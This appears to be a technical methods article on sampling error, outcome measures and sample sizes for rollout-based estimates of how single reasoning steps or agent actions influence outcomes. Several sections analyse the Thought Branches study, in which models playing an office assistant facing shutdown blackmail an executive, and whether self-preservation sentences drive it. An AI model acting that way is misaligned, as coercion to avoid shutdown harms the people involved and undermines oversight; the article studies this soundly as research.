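# Sampling error and compute cost in rollout-based estimates of causal influence

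## What a rollout-based influence estimate measures and why it is noisy

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different text and different answers, which makes it hard to tell what effect any single part of the text had. A model that solves a problem just after writing "let me try this another way" might have solved it without that sentence. To make a rollout-based influence estimate, researchers change the sentence, message or action they are studying, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the outcomes with those that follow the original.

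A model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The early sentences of its recorded reasoning, the trace, lean towards 20, which is five digits at four bits each. That answer is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits, 110. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the trace ends with the right answer, 19. To estimate whether sentence 13 made the difference, a researcher treats it as the step and the question plus sentences 1 to 12 as the prefix. The place between them is the intervention point. The researcher has the model continue from the prefix many times with sentence 13 kept, and many times with the model free to write another thirteenth sentence. Each continuation, run until it gives a final answer, is a rollout, and the two sets of rollouts are the original arm and the replacement arm. If 80% of the original arm and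 50% of the replacement arm reached 19, the estimated effect of the sentence would be 30 percentage points.

Those percentages are invented, but the trace is a real one from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). *Thought Anchors* reports that the model's chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumped at sentence 13.

The same scheme works for agents, which act through tools as well as writing. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated back office of an online shop, where an agent issues refunds and corrects stock. Canale and Soulis restore the shop to its exact state before a chosen action, substitute another action, and run five continuations with the same agent. They measure the success rate over these continuations and subtract the rate over five more in which they replay the agent's own action.

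In both cases the quantity is a total effect, because everything after the step is resampled in both arms. A replacement that damages the reasoning therefore counts as harmless if the model usually repairs the damage later, and a sentence's estimated influence includes all the effects it has through later steps.

### The Thought Anchors procedure

Bogdan and colleagues cut a trace just before a given sentence and sample 100 rollouts from the prefix. These rollouts, which each begin with a newly sampled sentence, form the replacement arm. Another 100 rollouts start just after the original sentence and form the original arm. Since the cut after one sentence is also the cut before the next, the same 100 rollouts can be used as the original arm for one sentence and the replacement arm for the next.

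They then count the final answers in each arm and use KL divergence, which is never negative, to measure how much the two answer distributions differ. They call the result resampling importance.

The last stage is a semantic filter, which is needed because the newly drawn sentence often means the same thing as the original. If the model writes "I'll convert it to decimal" where the trace had "let me convert this to decimal", the rollout provides little evidence about whether the sentence mattered. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, arranged so that sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. A rollout stays in the replacement arm only if the cosine similarity between its new sentence and the original is below 0.8. A new sentence that passes this filter is a valid replacement, and Bogdan and colleagues call the comparison restricted to valid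 replacements counterfactual importance.

The filter matters because paraphrases dilute the measured effect. Suppose a fifth of the draws are valid replacements and the rest are paraphrases that behave just like the original. A true effect of 30 points then appears as only 6 points in the unfiltered comparison.

However, the filter leaves fewer samples for each estimate. Its threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between original and resampled sentences in the whole dataset, so about half of all draws pass, but the share varies by sentence type. Sentences that state a plan or express doubt get many valid replacements, while calculations get fewer because the text before them largely dictates what comes next. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become high-variance when fewer than about ten valid replacements survive.

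Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) take this objection further in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. When the model is nearly deterministic, the number of valid replacements approaches zero and the filtered estimate becomes unreliable. They drop the filter and measure a step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, which is the success rate after the step minus the success rate from the prefix alone. Suppose a model evaluating a logical expression always works out a certain sub-expression on the way. The answer may well depend on that line, but its advantage is zero because the model was going to write it anyway. Advantage measures what changed when the model happened to draw this step, while the filtered measure is closer to what would change if the model had said something else. Both are worth knowing, but a study that reports "importance" without saying which one it measured is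 hard to interpret.

### What the 2025 study found

*Thought Anchors* tested DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, on problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and picked ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, and these 20 traces averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They sampled with a temperature (which controls how random the choice of token is) of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. They left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer, since the answer was nearly settled by then.

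A second language model sorted the sentences into eight functions. Among the common functions, sentences that set a plan and sentences that manage uncertainty, for instance by backtracking, scored as most influential. They scored above sentences that recall facts or carry out calculations, although calculation made up about a third of the text. The pattern held for a second distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same questions.

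An older method ranks sentences differently. It interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, and by that measure calculations matter most. But a forced answer cannot reflect work the model was about to do. In the base-16 example, this method misses the influence of sentence 13 entirely, because the sentence announces a conversion to decimal but does not yet supply the result. Letting each rollout run to its end removes this problem, which is the main argument for using rollouts despite the compute they require.

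The finding about planning comes from two small distilled models from 2025, tested on ten mathematics problems. Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per step on newer small models from the Qwen3 family. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model in its reasoning mode, calculations and uncertainty management were the steps that most often mattered in correct answers. In incorrect answers, the statement of the final answer mattered most often. Planning did not rank first in either case. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines, used no semantic filter, and counted a step only if it very probably shifted the chance of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Still, calculation ranks low in one study and high in the other, which is reason enough not to assume that planning sentences steer a current frontier model.

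Du and colleagues also found that only about 2% of steps passed their test when the 1.7-billion-parameter model ran without its reasoning mode, and even fewer passed with it. Most of the effects that such a study tries to measure are therefore close to zero, and sampling error has to be judged relative to effects that small.

### The sampling error of a rate and of a difference

Score each rollout 1 if it reaches the outcome of interest and 0 if it does not, and let p be the true probability of a 1. The score has mean p. Its square also has mean p, because 1 and 0 are their own squares. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

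Var(one rollout) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

With n independent rollouts, the variances add up to n·p(1 − p) for the total. Dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n²:

Var(rate) = p(1 − p)/n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. It is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for benchmark scores of 0 or 1, with a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

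An influence estimate is a difference between two such rates. The arms are sampled independently, so their errors do not cancel and the variances add:

SE(difference) = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

With 100 rollouts per arm and both rates near 0.5, each arm's rate has a variance of 0.25/100 = 0.0025, which is a standard error of 5 points. The difference between the arms has a variance of 0.005 and a standard error of 7.1 points, so its 95% interval is about plus or minus 14 points. A measured effect of 10 points is then compatible with a true effect anywhere from −4 to +24 points. If a sentence has no effect, the two arms will still differ by more than 14 points about one time in twenty.

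This is close to the worst case, because p(1 − p) peaks at 0.5. With both rates near 0.1, the standard error of the difference drops to 4.2 points. Sampling noise is therefore greatest on problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. There is still good reason to choose them, because hardly any sentence can change the outcome on a problem the model always solves.

The semantic filter makes things worse, since it thins out one arm and leaves the other alone. With 100 rollouts in the original arm and both rates near 0.5, the formula gives:

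| Valid replacements | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7.1 points | ±14 points |
| 50 | 8.7 points | ±17 points |
| 25 | 11.2 points | ±22 points |
| 10 | 16.6 points | ±32 points |

The second row is the average case for a median threshold. With ten valid replacements, a sentence would need a very large effect to stand out from the sampling noise.

When neighbouring sentences share a batch, sampling error in that batch also shifts their influence estimates in opposite directions. If the batch between sentences 12 and 13 contains too many correct answers by chance, sentence 12 looks more helpful than it is and sentence 13 looks less helpful. An isolated spike in a plot of accuracy along the trace can therefore come from sampling error in a single batch.

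With fewer rollouts, a single estimate provides very little information. Suppose a replacement action in Canale and Soulis's shop raises the agent's success rate to 50%, from the 3.5% that the retained failures averaged when restarted unchanged. With five rollouts per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 24 points. The design works because its headline score averages over 62 failed runs, which reduces the rollout part of the error to about 3 points. It is therefore much better for ranking diagnosers than for determining whether a particular repair worked.

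The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Most decisions about sample size are based on this relationship.

### Other sources of variation

The formula covers random variation between rollouts, given a particular prefix and method of drawing replacements. Several other sources of variation remain, and some of them do not shrink however many rollouts a study runs.

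The estimate depends partly on which replacement sentences are drawn. In *Thought Anchors*, every rollout in the replacement arm starts with its own newly drawn sentence, so the simple standard-error formula already includes this variation. The formula misses it when a study draws a few replacements and runs many rollouts from each. For example, suppose a study runs 20 rollouts from each of five replacements, and the replacements' own success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance of the arm's success rate is then 0.04/5 from the replacements plus 0.21/100 from the rollouts, which gives a standard error of 10 points. The simple formula for 100 rollouts gives 5 points.

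An influence estimate depends on which trace was studied. Sentence 13 exists in one trace, and another run on the same question may never contain anything like it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is not enough to support causal claims about a model. In one experiment, on how a model screens résumés, they sampled 500 traces for each version of a résumé, ran only one rollout per sentence, and averaged over clusters of similar sentences.

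The choice of tasks adds noise to an influence estimate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this kind of noise from the noise in sampling answers to a fixed question. Averaging more answers per question reduces only the sampling noise. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark, which means that 59% to 95% of the variance in scores lies between tasks and repeated runs could reduce only the remaining 5% to 41%. Influence estimates are probably less affected than raw scores, because both arms of the comparison use the same task. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise in their difference comes mostly from sampling answers. But a general claim about planning sentences still rests on ten problems, and running thousands of rollouts on each doesn't reduce the noise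 from the choice of problems.

**Errors of a judge model.** A program can check a number, but outcomes such as "the reply contains a threat" usually need a second language model as judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that if the judge recognises a share q₁ of true successes and a share q₀ of true failures, the measured rate is (q₀ + q₁ − 1) times the true rate, plus a constant. Subtracting one arm's rate from the other's removes the constant but not the factor, so a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 turns a true effect of 20 points into 12. More rollouts reduce the noise in this estimate but not the bias. This calculation assumes that q₁ and q₀ are the same in both arms. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models whose answers a judge graded with different accuracy, and a correction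 that ignored the mismatch reversed the sign of the difference. Two arms from one model should be more alike than two models, but a replacement that changes the style of all the text after it could cause the same problem. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, recommends rule-based outcomes for anything that people need to trust.

**Nondeterministic serving.** Even with identical random seeds, the software that runs a model can return different text, because the order in which it adds up rounded numbers depends on which other requests it is processing. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, submitted the same batch of rollouts twice with the same seeds to estimate the effect of single tokens at points where the model was nearly undecided. Between 9% and 23% of the usable estimates changed sign or moved to or from zero. Batch-invariant kernels, which fix the order of the arithmetic,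 eliminated the disagreement. Matteson's reference runs resumed from the model's stored internal state. Restarting from the prefix as plain text instead added further disagreement but no detectable bias. For a study that draws fresh seeds for every rollout, this variation looks more like ordinary sampling error that a fixed seed fails to remove than an extra error to add to the formula. However, using the same seeds in two arms does not match them as intended.

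Researchers rarely measure the combined effect of these other sources of variance. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports one measurement from training agents to write software. Doubling the number of alternatives sampled per decision point raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the estimates by 21%, compared with the 41% expected if that sampling were the only source of variance.

### What noise does to a causal claim

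A step was a cause if the true difference between the arms is not zero. Noise can make the estimated difference nonzero even when the true difference is zero, and this is most likely to mislead a researcher who picks the largest estimates from a long trace. Some of those steps have real effects and others rank high by chance, and even the real effects tend to be overestimated.

Du and colleagues measured this problem by splitting the 50 rollouts at each position into two halves. They tested every step separately on the first half, then retested the flagged steps on the second. Only 10% to 36% of the flagged steps passed again. Some real effects would fail a second test with just 25 rollouts per arm, so the low pass rate alone doesn't show that most of the flagged steps were noise. The direction of the effect is stronger evidence. It agreed between the halves in 51% to 69% of cases, when chance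 would give 50%. The estimated effects also shrank to between 15% and 59% of their first size. A researcher who had stopped after the first half would have had a list of "causes" that were mostly noise, each with a plausible sentence that seemed to explain why it mattered.

Claims that a step was *not* a cause need just as much care. With an interval of plus or minus 14 points, a measured effect of zero rules out large effects but not a 10-point one. Macar and colleagues make such a claim about a test scenario in which a model, playing an office assistant due for shutdown, can blackmail the executive responsible. Some traces contain sentences about the model's own survival, which could be read as its motive. Across four models, with 20 blackmail traces each and 100 rollouts per sentence, these sentences had almost no influence on the outcome. An average over many sentences and traces can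 support that claim far better than a single estimate could.

The finding also depends on a stricter filter. Models often restate a removed idea a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues counted only rollouts in which the idea never came back. With the ordinary filter, all types of sentence looked about equally important, so they could not tell which ones drove the blackmail. The stricter filter isolates an idea's effect better, but it discards more rollouts, which leaves fewer for each estimate.

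## Choosing the outcome measure

Each arm of a study produces a set of outcomes, such as final answers, emails, or refunds. An influence estimate reduces the difference between two arms' outcomes to one number. Researchers mostly use one of four measures: the signed shift in success rate, total variation distance, KL divergence, or the difference in graded judge scores. The measure affects which steps look influential and how many rollouts the study needs, so it is worth choosing before the first rollout.

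### What each measure detects and misses

The signed shift is the success rate in the original arm minus the rate in the replacement arm. It shows the direction of an effect, and its estimate is unbiased, so estimates for many steps with no effect average to zero. Its standard error is about 7 percentage points with 100 rollouts per arm.

"Success" can be any yes-or-no event, including one partway through a rollout. Bogdan and colleagues measured the signed change in the probability of a later sentence caused by an earlier one. In one of their traces, a model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A sentence that added up the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22. An unsigned measure would have given both a positive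 score. Bogdan and colleagues also describe influences of 0.06 to 0.12 on another sentence as sizeable, but with at most 100 rollouts per arm, such differences are hard to tell from zero unless the later sentence is rare.

The signed shift misses any change that leaves the success rate unchanged. Suppose 60% of rollouts in both arms end in blackmail, but the other 40% end in whistleblowing in the original arm and in calm acceptance of a shutdown in the replacement arm. The step made a large difference, but the shift in the blackmail rate is zero.

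Total variation distance picks up such changes. With P_k as the share of outcome k in the replacement arm and Q_k as its share in the original arm, it is

TV = ½ Σ |P_k − Q_k|

The total variation distance is the share of rollouts in one arm that would have to change outcome for the two arms to match, which is 40% in the example. With only two outcomes, it equals the size of the shift without its sign. Because it adds up absolute differences, chance differences don't cancel, and the estimate is above zero on average even when a step has no effect. With 100 rollouts per arm and no effect, the estimate averages 5.6 percentage points for two equally likely outcomes and 12.6 for six.

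KL divergence also covers every outcome, but it compares the shares as ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_k ln(P_k/Q_k)

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Bogdan and colleagues put the replacement arm first, as do Macar and colleagues. For a yes-or-no outcome, some true values are:

| Rate in replacement arm | Rate in original arm | Shift | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
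| 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 points | 0.020 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 20 points | 0.087 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 4 points | 0.041 |

When the probabilities are near one half, the divergence is about twice the square of the shift, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples it. Close to 0 or 1, much smaller shifts produce the same divergence. The 4-point shift in the last row has twice the divergence of the 10-point shift in the first, because the failure rate differs by a factor of five between the arms. This sensitivity makes sense when the rare outcome is the one people worry about, such as an agent deleting customer records. But KL divergence doesn't show which outcome changed or in which direction, and it depends on the order of the arms. With the original arm first, the divergence in the last row would be 0.025.

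The squaring also makes the estimate noisier relative to its size. With 100 rollouts per arm, the 20-point shift in the table has a standard error of 6.8 points, a third of the effect. The KL estimate from the same rollouts has a standard error of about 0.06, more than two thirds of the true value of 0.087.

A graded judge score suits behaviour that comes in degrees. A judge model rates each rollout, say from 0 to 10, and the effect is the difference in mean rating between the arms. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a study of unwanted behaviours in Google's Gemini models, uses both graded and yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers repeatedly tell Gemini that it is wrong, and a judge rates the intensity of the negative emotion in its responses from 0 to 10. They also measure the percentage of rollouts in which Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026.

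If two groups of n₁ and n₂ rollouts have ratings with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference in means is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂). When ratings follow a bell curve, splitting them at the median into "high" and "low" loses information, so the study needs about 57% more rollouts to detect the same small effect. Graded scores lose this advantage over the split when nearly every rollout scores 0 or 10. The mean also doesn't show how the ratings are distributed. An average of 5 could mean that the model resisted moderately in every rollout, or that it accepted the shutdown in half of them and resorted to blackmail in the other half.

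### Estimating KL divergence from rollouts

The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, puts the observed shares into the formula as if they were the true probabilities. The estimate is infinite when an outcome occurs in the replacement arm but never in the original arm, because the formula then divides by zero. (An outcome that occurs only in the original arm adds nothing to the sum.) Infinite estimates are common when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. In the last row of the table, an original arm of 100 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

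The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small pseudo-count a to the count for each of the K possible outcomes, so that an outcome that occurs c times in n rollouts gets a share of (c + a)/(n + aK). Suppose there are six possible outcomes, all 100 original rollouts end in blackmail, and 5 of 100 replacement rollouts end in whistleblowing instead. The divergence is 0.26 with a pseudo-count of 0.01, 0.08 with 0.5, and 0.06 with 1. A reported KL value is therefore hard to interpret without the smoothing rule.

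Smoothing can also create a difference where there is none. If all 100 original rollouts and all 10 valid replacements end in blackmail, a pseudo-count of 1 per outcome gives a divergence of 0.37, because the pseudo-counts pull the smaller arm much further towards an even spread. Distributing the pseudo-counts in proportion to the outcome shares in the two arms combined avoids this.

The plug-in estimate is also biased upwards. When the two arms are close, the divergence is approximately

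½ Σ (P_k − Q_k)²/p_k

where p_k is the true probability of outcome k. If the step has no effect, the observed shares still differ by chance, and the expected value of (P_k − Q_k)² is p_k(1 − p_k)(1/n + 1/m) for arms of n and m rollouts. Dividing by p_k leaves 1 − p_k, and these terms add up to K − 1. The expected estimate for a step with no effect is therefore about

(K − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

With 100 rollouts per arm, the average estimated divergence for a step with no effect is 0.01 nats with two outcomes and 0.05 with six. The six-outcome average is more than twice the divergence of a true shift from 50% to 60% in a yes-or-no outcome. About one in twenty steps with no effect would exceed 0.038 nats with two outcomes, or 0.11 with six.

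K here is the number of outcomes that occur fairly regularly. An outcome too rare to appear adds almost nothing. Mathematics problems can have many wrong answers that each occur once or twice, which makes K hard to determine. Counting all wrong answers as one outcome solves this, but the measure then misses shifts from one wrong answer to another.

The semantic filter increases the bias because it shrinks the replacement arm. With 100 rollouts in the original arm, the formula gives these values for a step with no effect:

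| Valid replacements | Two outcomes | Six outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.275 |

The formula is only approximate in the bottom row, but sentences with few valid replacements clearly get inflated scores. In *Thought Anchors*, this bias pushes in the opposite direction from the main finding. Calculations get fewer valid replacements than plans, so the bias should inflate their scores more, yet they still scored lower.

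Averaging over many sentences reduces the random error but not the bias, which can be large. *Exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, a small follow-up to *Thought Anchors*, uses 12 rollouts and computes the divergence between the accuracy of rollouts whose new sentence resembles the original and that of the rest. Even if the rollouts split six and six, the formula gives about 0.17 for a sentence with no effect, the same as for a true shift in accuracy from 50% to 77%. The post reports that the importance of planning sentences doubled after the researcher disabled certain attention heads. But disabling heads also changed how similar some of the new sentences were to the originals, so the bias may have changed too.

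### Bias corrections and the permutation baseline

The easiest correction is to subtract (K − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m) from each estimate. Some corrected values will be negative and should be left negative when averaging, because setting them to zero brings back part of the bias. The correction is most accurate for steps with little or no effect, which are usually the majority.

Another method corrects the bias without a value for K. The bias is roughly proportional to 1/n + 1/m, so halving the rollouts in both arms doubles it. A researcher can split each arm into halves, compute the divergence for each pair of halves, and subtract the average from twice the full-sample divergence. This cancels the bias but makes the estimate noisier.

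A permutation baseline is safer than either when outcomes are rare or smoothing matters. The researcher pools the outcomes from both arms, shuffles them, and splits them into two new arms of the original sizes. Any difference between the new arms is due to chance. The average divergence over perhaps a thousand shuffles, each smoothed in the same way as the real estimate, shows how large the bias is. The share of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the observed one gives a p-value. The shuffle treats rollouts as independent, so it understates the noise when many of them share one replacement sentence.

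Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) use a related baseline in *Inherited, Not Invented*, which studies how reasoning models came to write "wait" so often. They compare how a model uses the word at different points in its training, and measure the change against the difference between two halves of the base model's data. Each half is smaller than a full sample, so this baseline tends to be high, which makes the comparison cautious. They also use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but compares each distribution with the average of the two. The average contains every outcome that occurs in either distribution, so the result is always finite, though it is still biased upward.

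### The blackmail study in Thought Branches

The main result of *Thought Branches* on blackmail depends on very small KL values. Macar and colleagues tested two Qwen models, a Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the final responses into six categories: acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. Under the stricter filter against restated ideas, sentences about self-preservation had an average KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

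Those values are lower than noise alone should produce. With the study's 100 rollouts per arm, the plug-in estimate for a sentence with no effect should average about 0.05 with six outcomes and 0.01 with two, and the filter should raise it further. An expected value of 0.002 would require 2,500 rollouts per arm with six outcomes, or 500 with two. Something in the calculation or the data must have lowered the estimates.

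One possible explanation is that Macar and colleagues pooled rollouts from many sentences before computing the divergence, or smoothed the counts heavily. Another is that the outcome may already have been settled at most of these sentences, so that nearly every rollout in both arms fell into the same category. The paper's methods section and methods appendix define the measure as a divergence between multiclass distributions, but don't specify any smoothing or pooling, or how the judge's labels become a single category. The judge is instructed to choose the one category that best describes the dominant strategy, but is also told that several categories can be true at once, and its answer form has a separate true-or-false entry for each. Anyone reproducing the numbers has to take these details from the released code.

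The meaning of a small divergence depends on how it was measured and where in the trace. If Macar and colleagues pooled the rollouts before computing the divergence, a small value shows only that the net effect was small, since sentences that encourage blackmail could cancel out sentences that discourage it. Heavy smoothing would have shrunk real effects along with the noise. If the outcome was already settled, the same thought might have mattered more earlier in the trace.

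Taken at face value, the numbers rule out a large average effect. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.003 means that at most 3.9% of outcomes change, however many categories there are. The same limit applies to an average over sentences, but individual sentences can exceed it. If one sentence in a hundred had a divergence of 0.3, equivalent to a shift from 50% to 84%, and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.003.

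Another experiment in the paper makes the null result more convincing. Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences at various points in the traces and measured the change in the blackmail rate, which was also close to zero. This change is signed, so neither the bias of KL divergence nor the choice of smoothing affects it. The labelling rule also supports the null result. The labelling model had to mark a plan as self-preservation whenever it emphasised survival, which should, if anything, have raised that category's measured influence.

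The finding that planning sentences matter more is less secure. Macar and colleagues report that plans are hard to remove because the model tends to restate them. Fewer rollouts therefore survive the strict filter, which increases the bias. By the formula, a category with 10 surviving rollouts per sentence would have almost four times the bias of a category with 50. Pooling would lower both values but leave their ratio about the same. A bias shared by all sentence types could also explain why they score similarly under the ordinary filter. Macar and colleagues attribute this similarity to removed ideas coming back. A permutation baseline for each category would help separate these explanations.

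The small values support only the claim that, in this scenario, sentences about survival are rarely the point at which these models turn towards blackmail. A model could still have a motive to survive that acts through its prompt or other sentences. Macar and colleagues call the result a "null finding" and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models.

### How judge errors affect each measure

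Judge errors shrink KL divergence more than they shrink the signed shift, because the divergence depends on the square of the shift. The judge in the earlier example recognises 90% of successes and 70% of failures. If the true success rates are 50% in the replacement arm and 70% in the original arm, the measured rates are 60% and 72%. The shift falls by 40%, from 20 points to 12, while the divergence falls by 62%, from 0.087 to 0.033.

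If the judge makes the same errors at the same rates in both arms, those errors can hide a difference but cannot create one, apart from sampling error. This holds for the signed shift, total variation distance and KL divergence. Errors that differ between the arms are more dangerous because they can create a difference. In the blackmail study, the boundary between explicit blackmail and a veiled threat depends on whether the model clearly states that it will expose the secret itself. A replacement sentence that makes the final email less direct could move responses across that boundary even when the threat is just as real. Total variation distance and KL divergence would count this as a change in behaviour. Merging the two categories would remove the problem, but it would also hide real changes from one to the other.

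Judges can also get trends wrong. Kou and colleagues found that a language model's labels of when a reasoning model revises its work showed the opposite trend to human labels. To check for this, researchers can have people label a random sample of rollouts from each arm, without knowing which arm they came from, and compare the judge's error rates in the two arms. Graded scores need the same check, since a judge may rate a longer or more emotional response higher even when the underlying behaviour is the same.

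### The comparison in FOCUS

Estimating KL divergence can need far more rollouts when there are many possible outcomes. *FOCUS* (Dixit, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for shortening an agent's history by deleting spans that won't affect later decisions. Each span contains some reasoning, an action and its result. In principle, a span's score would be the KL divergence between the agent's future behaviour with and without that span. In practice, a draft model, which can be smaller than the agent and need less compute, sketches several plans for the rest of the task and cites the spans that each plan depends on. A span's score is the share of plans that cite it.

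Dixit and colleagues compared the two scores on saved runs from two agent benchmarks, OfficeBench and AppWorld, using 30 points from each where the history needed shortening. On OfficeBench, the draft model's choice of which spans to keep settled after about 10 samples, while the choice based on KL divergence took about 1,000. They conclude that estimating this kind of utility with KL divergence is intractable in practice.

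The factor of 100 doesn't apply to a study of final answers. Their divergence covers a vocabulary of possible future actions, which they had a language model list. An agent may have many plausible next actions that each occur rarely, and the plug-in estimate is least accurate in that situation. Its error also fell slowly, by about a third for every tenfold increase in samples, whereas ordinary sampling error would fall by about two thirds. A divergence over two or six final outcomes should be much easier to estimate accurately.

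The draft score is also easier to estimate because it is a simple proportion, and about 92% of spans on AppWorld scored close to 0 or 1, where proportions have the least sampling noise. Dixit and colleagues tested each method against its own final decision, so the factor of 100 describes how quickly a method becomes consistent with itself, not how accurate it is. The sets of spans that the two methods kept overlapped heavily, with coefficients of 0.85 on OfficeBench and 0.90 on AppWorld, but the rank correlations between their decisions were only 0.39 and 0.48. The information a model predicts it will need therefore only partly matches the information that changes its behaviour.

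Dixit and colleagues point out that KL divergence can only be zero or infinite when an agent always picks its most likely action, because each distribution then puts all its weight on a single action. They suggest total variation distance as a bounded alternative.

### Which measure suits which question

In most studies, researchers want to know whether a step made a particular outcome more or less likely. The signed shift measures this directly, and readers can understand it without converting it. It is a good choice for outcomes such as a correct answer, a completed task or blackmail, even when a judge has sorted the responses into finer categories. Macar and colleagues themselves used it for a yes-or-no decision about résumés.

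Averaging signed shifts doesn't work for a question about the typical size of effects, because positive and negative effects cancel. The square of each shift avoids the cancellation but includes sampling noise, which can be subtracted:

(p̂₁ − p̂₂)² − p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/(n₁ − 1) − p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/(n₂ − 1)

Here p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the observed success rates in the two arms. This estimate of the squared effect is unbiased, so it can be averaged over any number of steps before taking the square root. With 100 rollouts per arm and rates near one half, the noise terms add up to about 0.005. If the average squared shift were 0.006, the typical effect would be about 3 percentage points, but without the correction it would appear to be nearly 8.

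Total variation distance over a short, fixed list of categories suits steps that might change the kind of response without changing the success rate. It is easier to explain than KL divergence and can't become infinite. It needs a permutation baseline and should be reported with the shift in each category, so that readers can see what changed. KL divergence makes sense when proportional changes in rare outcomes matter, or when a study must be comparable with earlier work that used it. A study that uses KL divergence should report the order of the arms, the smoothing rule and the number of valid replacements. A graded score is best for behaviour that varies in intensity, provided that the judge's scores agree with human ratings in both arms.

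If a paper publishes the number of rollouts that ended in each outcome, for every step and both arms, readers can compute the shift, the distance or the divergence themselves, with whatever smoothing they prefer.

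## How many rollouts each intervention point needs

A study that measures a signed shift needs enough rollouts to detect the smallest effect that would matter to its question. Researchers have to choose that effect before they start, together with two error rates. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when a step has no effect, and most studies set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting the chosen effect when it exists, and the usual target is 80%. The number of rollouts in each arm is then

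n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two arms, and δ is the difference between them. The square brackets contain the variance of one rollout from each arm, so dividing them by n gives the squared standard error of the difference. At the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96 because a difference is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84 because estimates scatter around the true effect and 80% of them land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true effect must therefore be 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives the formula, with (z₁ + z₂)² equal to 7.85. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this calculation in a free Python library for comparing evaluations.

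The table gives the rollouts per arm for a step that raises the success rate from three different base rates:

| Size of the rise | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.1 | Base rate 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1,562 | 683 | 266 |
| 10 points | 385 | 197 | 99 |
| 20 points | 91 | 59 | 38 |
| 30 points | 36 | 29 | 21 |

Detecting a fall in an outcome's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 takes as many rollouts as detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. A shift of a given size takes fewer rollouts to detect near 0 or 1, because outcomes vary less there. But effects on rare outcomes tend to be small in percentage points. If a step doubles the rate of blackmail from 1% to 2%, detecting the change takes about 2,300 rollouts per arm.

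With 100 rollouts per arm and a base rate of 0.5, the smallest effect a study can detect with 80% power is about 19 percentage points. With 50 rollouts per arm, it is about 26 points. Even with 100 rollouts per arm, a study would detect a true effect of 10 points only 30% of the time.

Setting δ to the largest effect found at any step in a small pilot usually makes the study too small, because the largest of many noisy estimates is probably an overestimate. If the pilot shows an effect of 20 points and the true effect is 10, the study will have 91 rollouts per arm when it needs 385. A study that tests many steps needs even more.

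Claims that a step made no difference need a different calculation. To rule out effects of 5 percentage points or more, the 95% interval has to fit between −5 and +5. With both rates near 0.5, that takes about 770 rollouts per arm if the estimated difference is exactly zero, and more otherwise.

### Intervals and tests for small counts

The formula assumes the estimated rate follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when one of the outcomes occurs only a few times. The usual 95% interval has the same problem. If none of 20 rollouts succeeds, the estimated rate and its estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval contains only 0 and would wrongly suggest that the model can never succeed.

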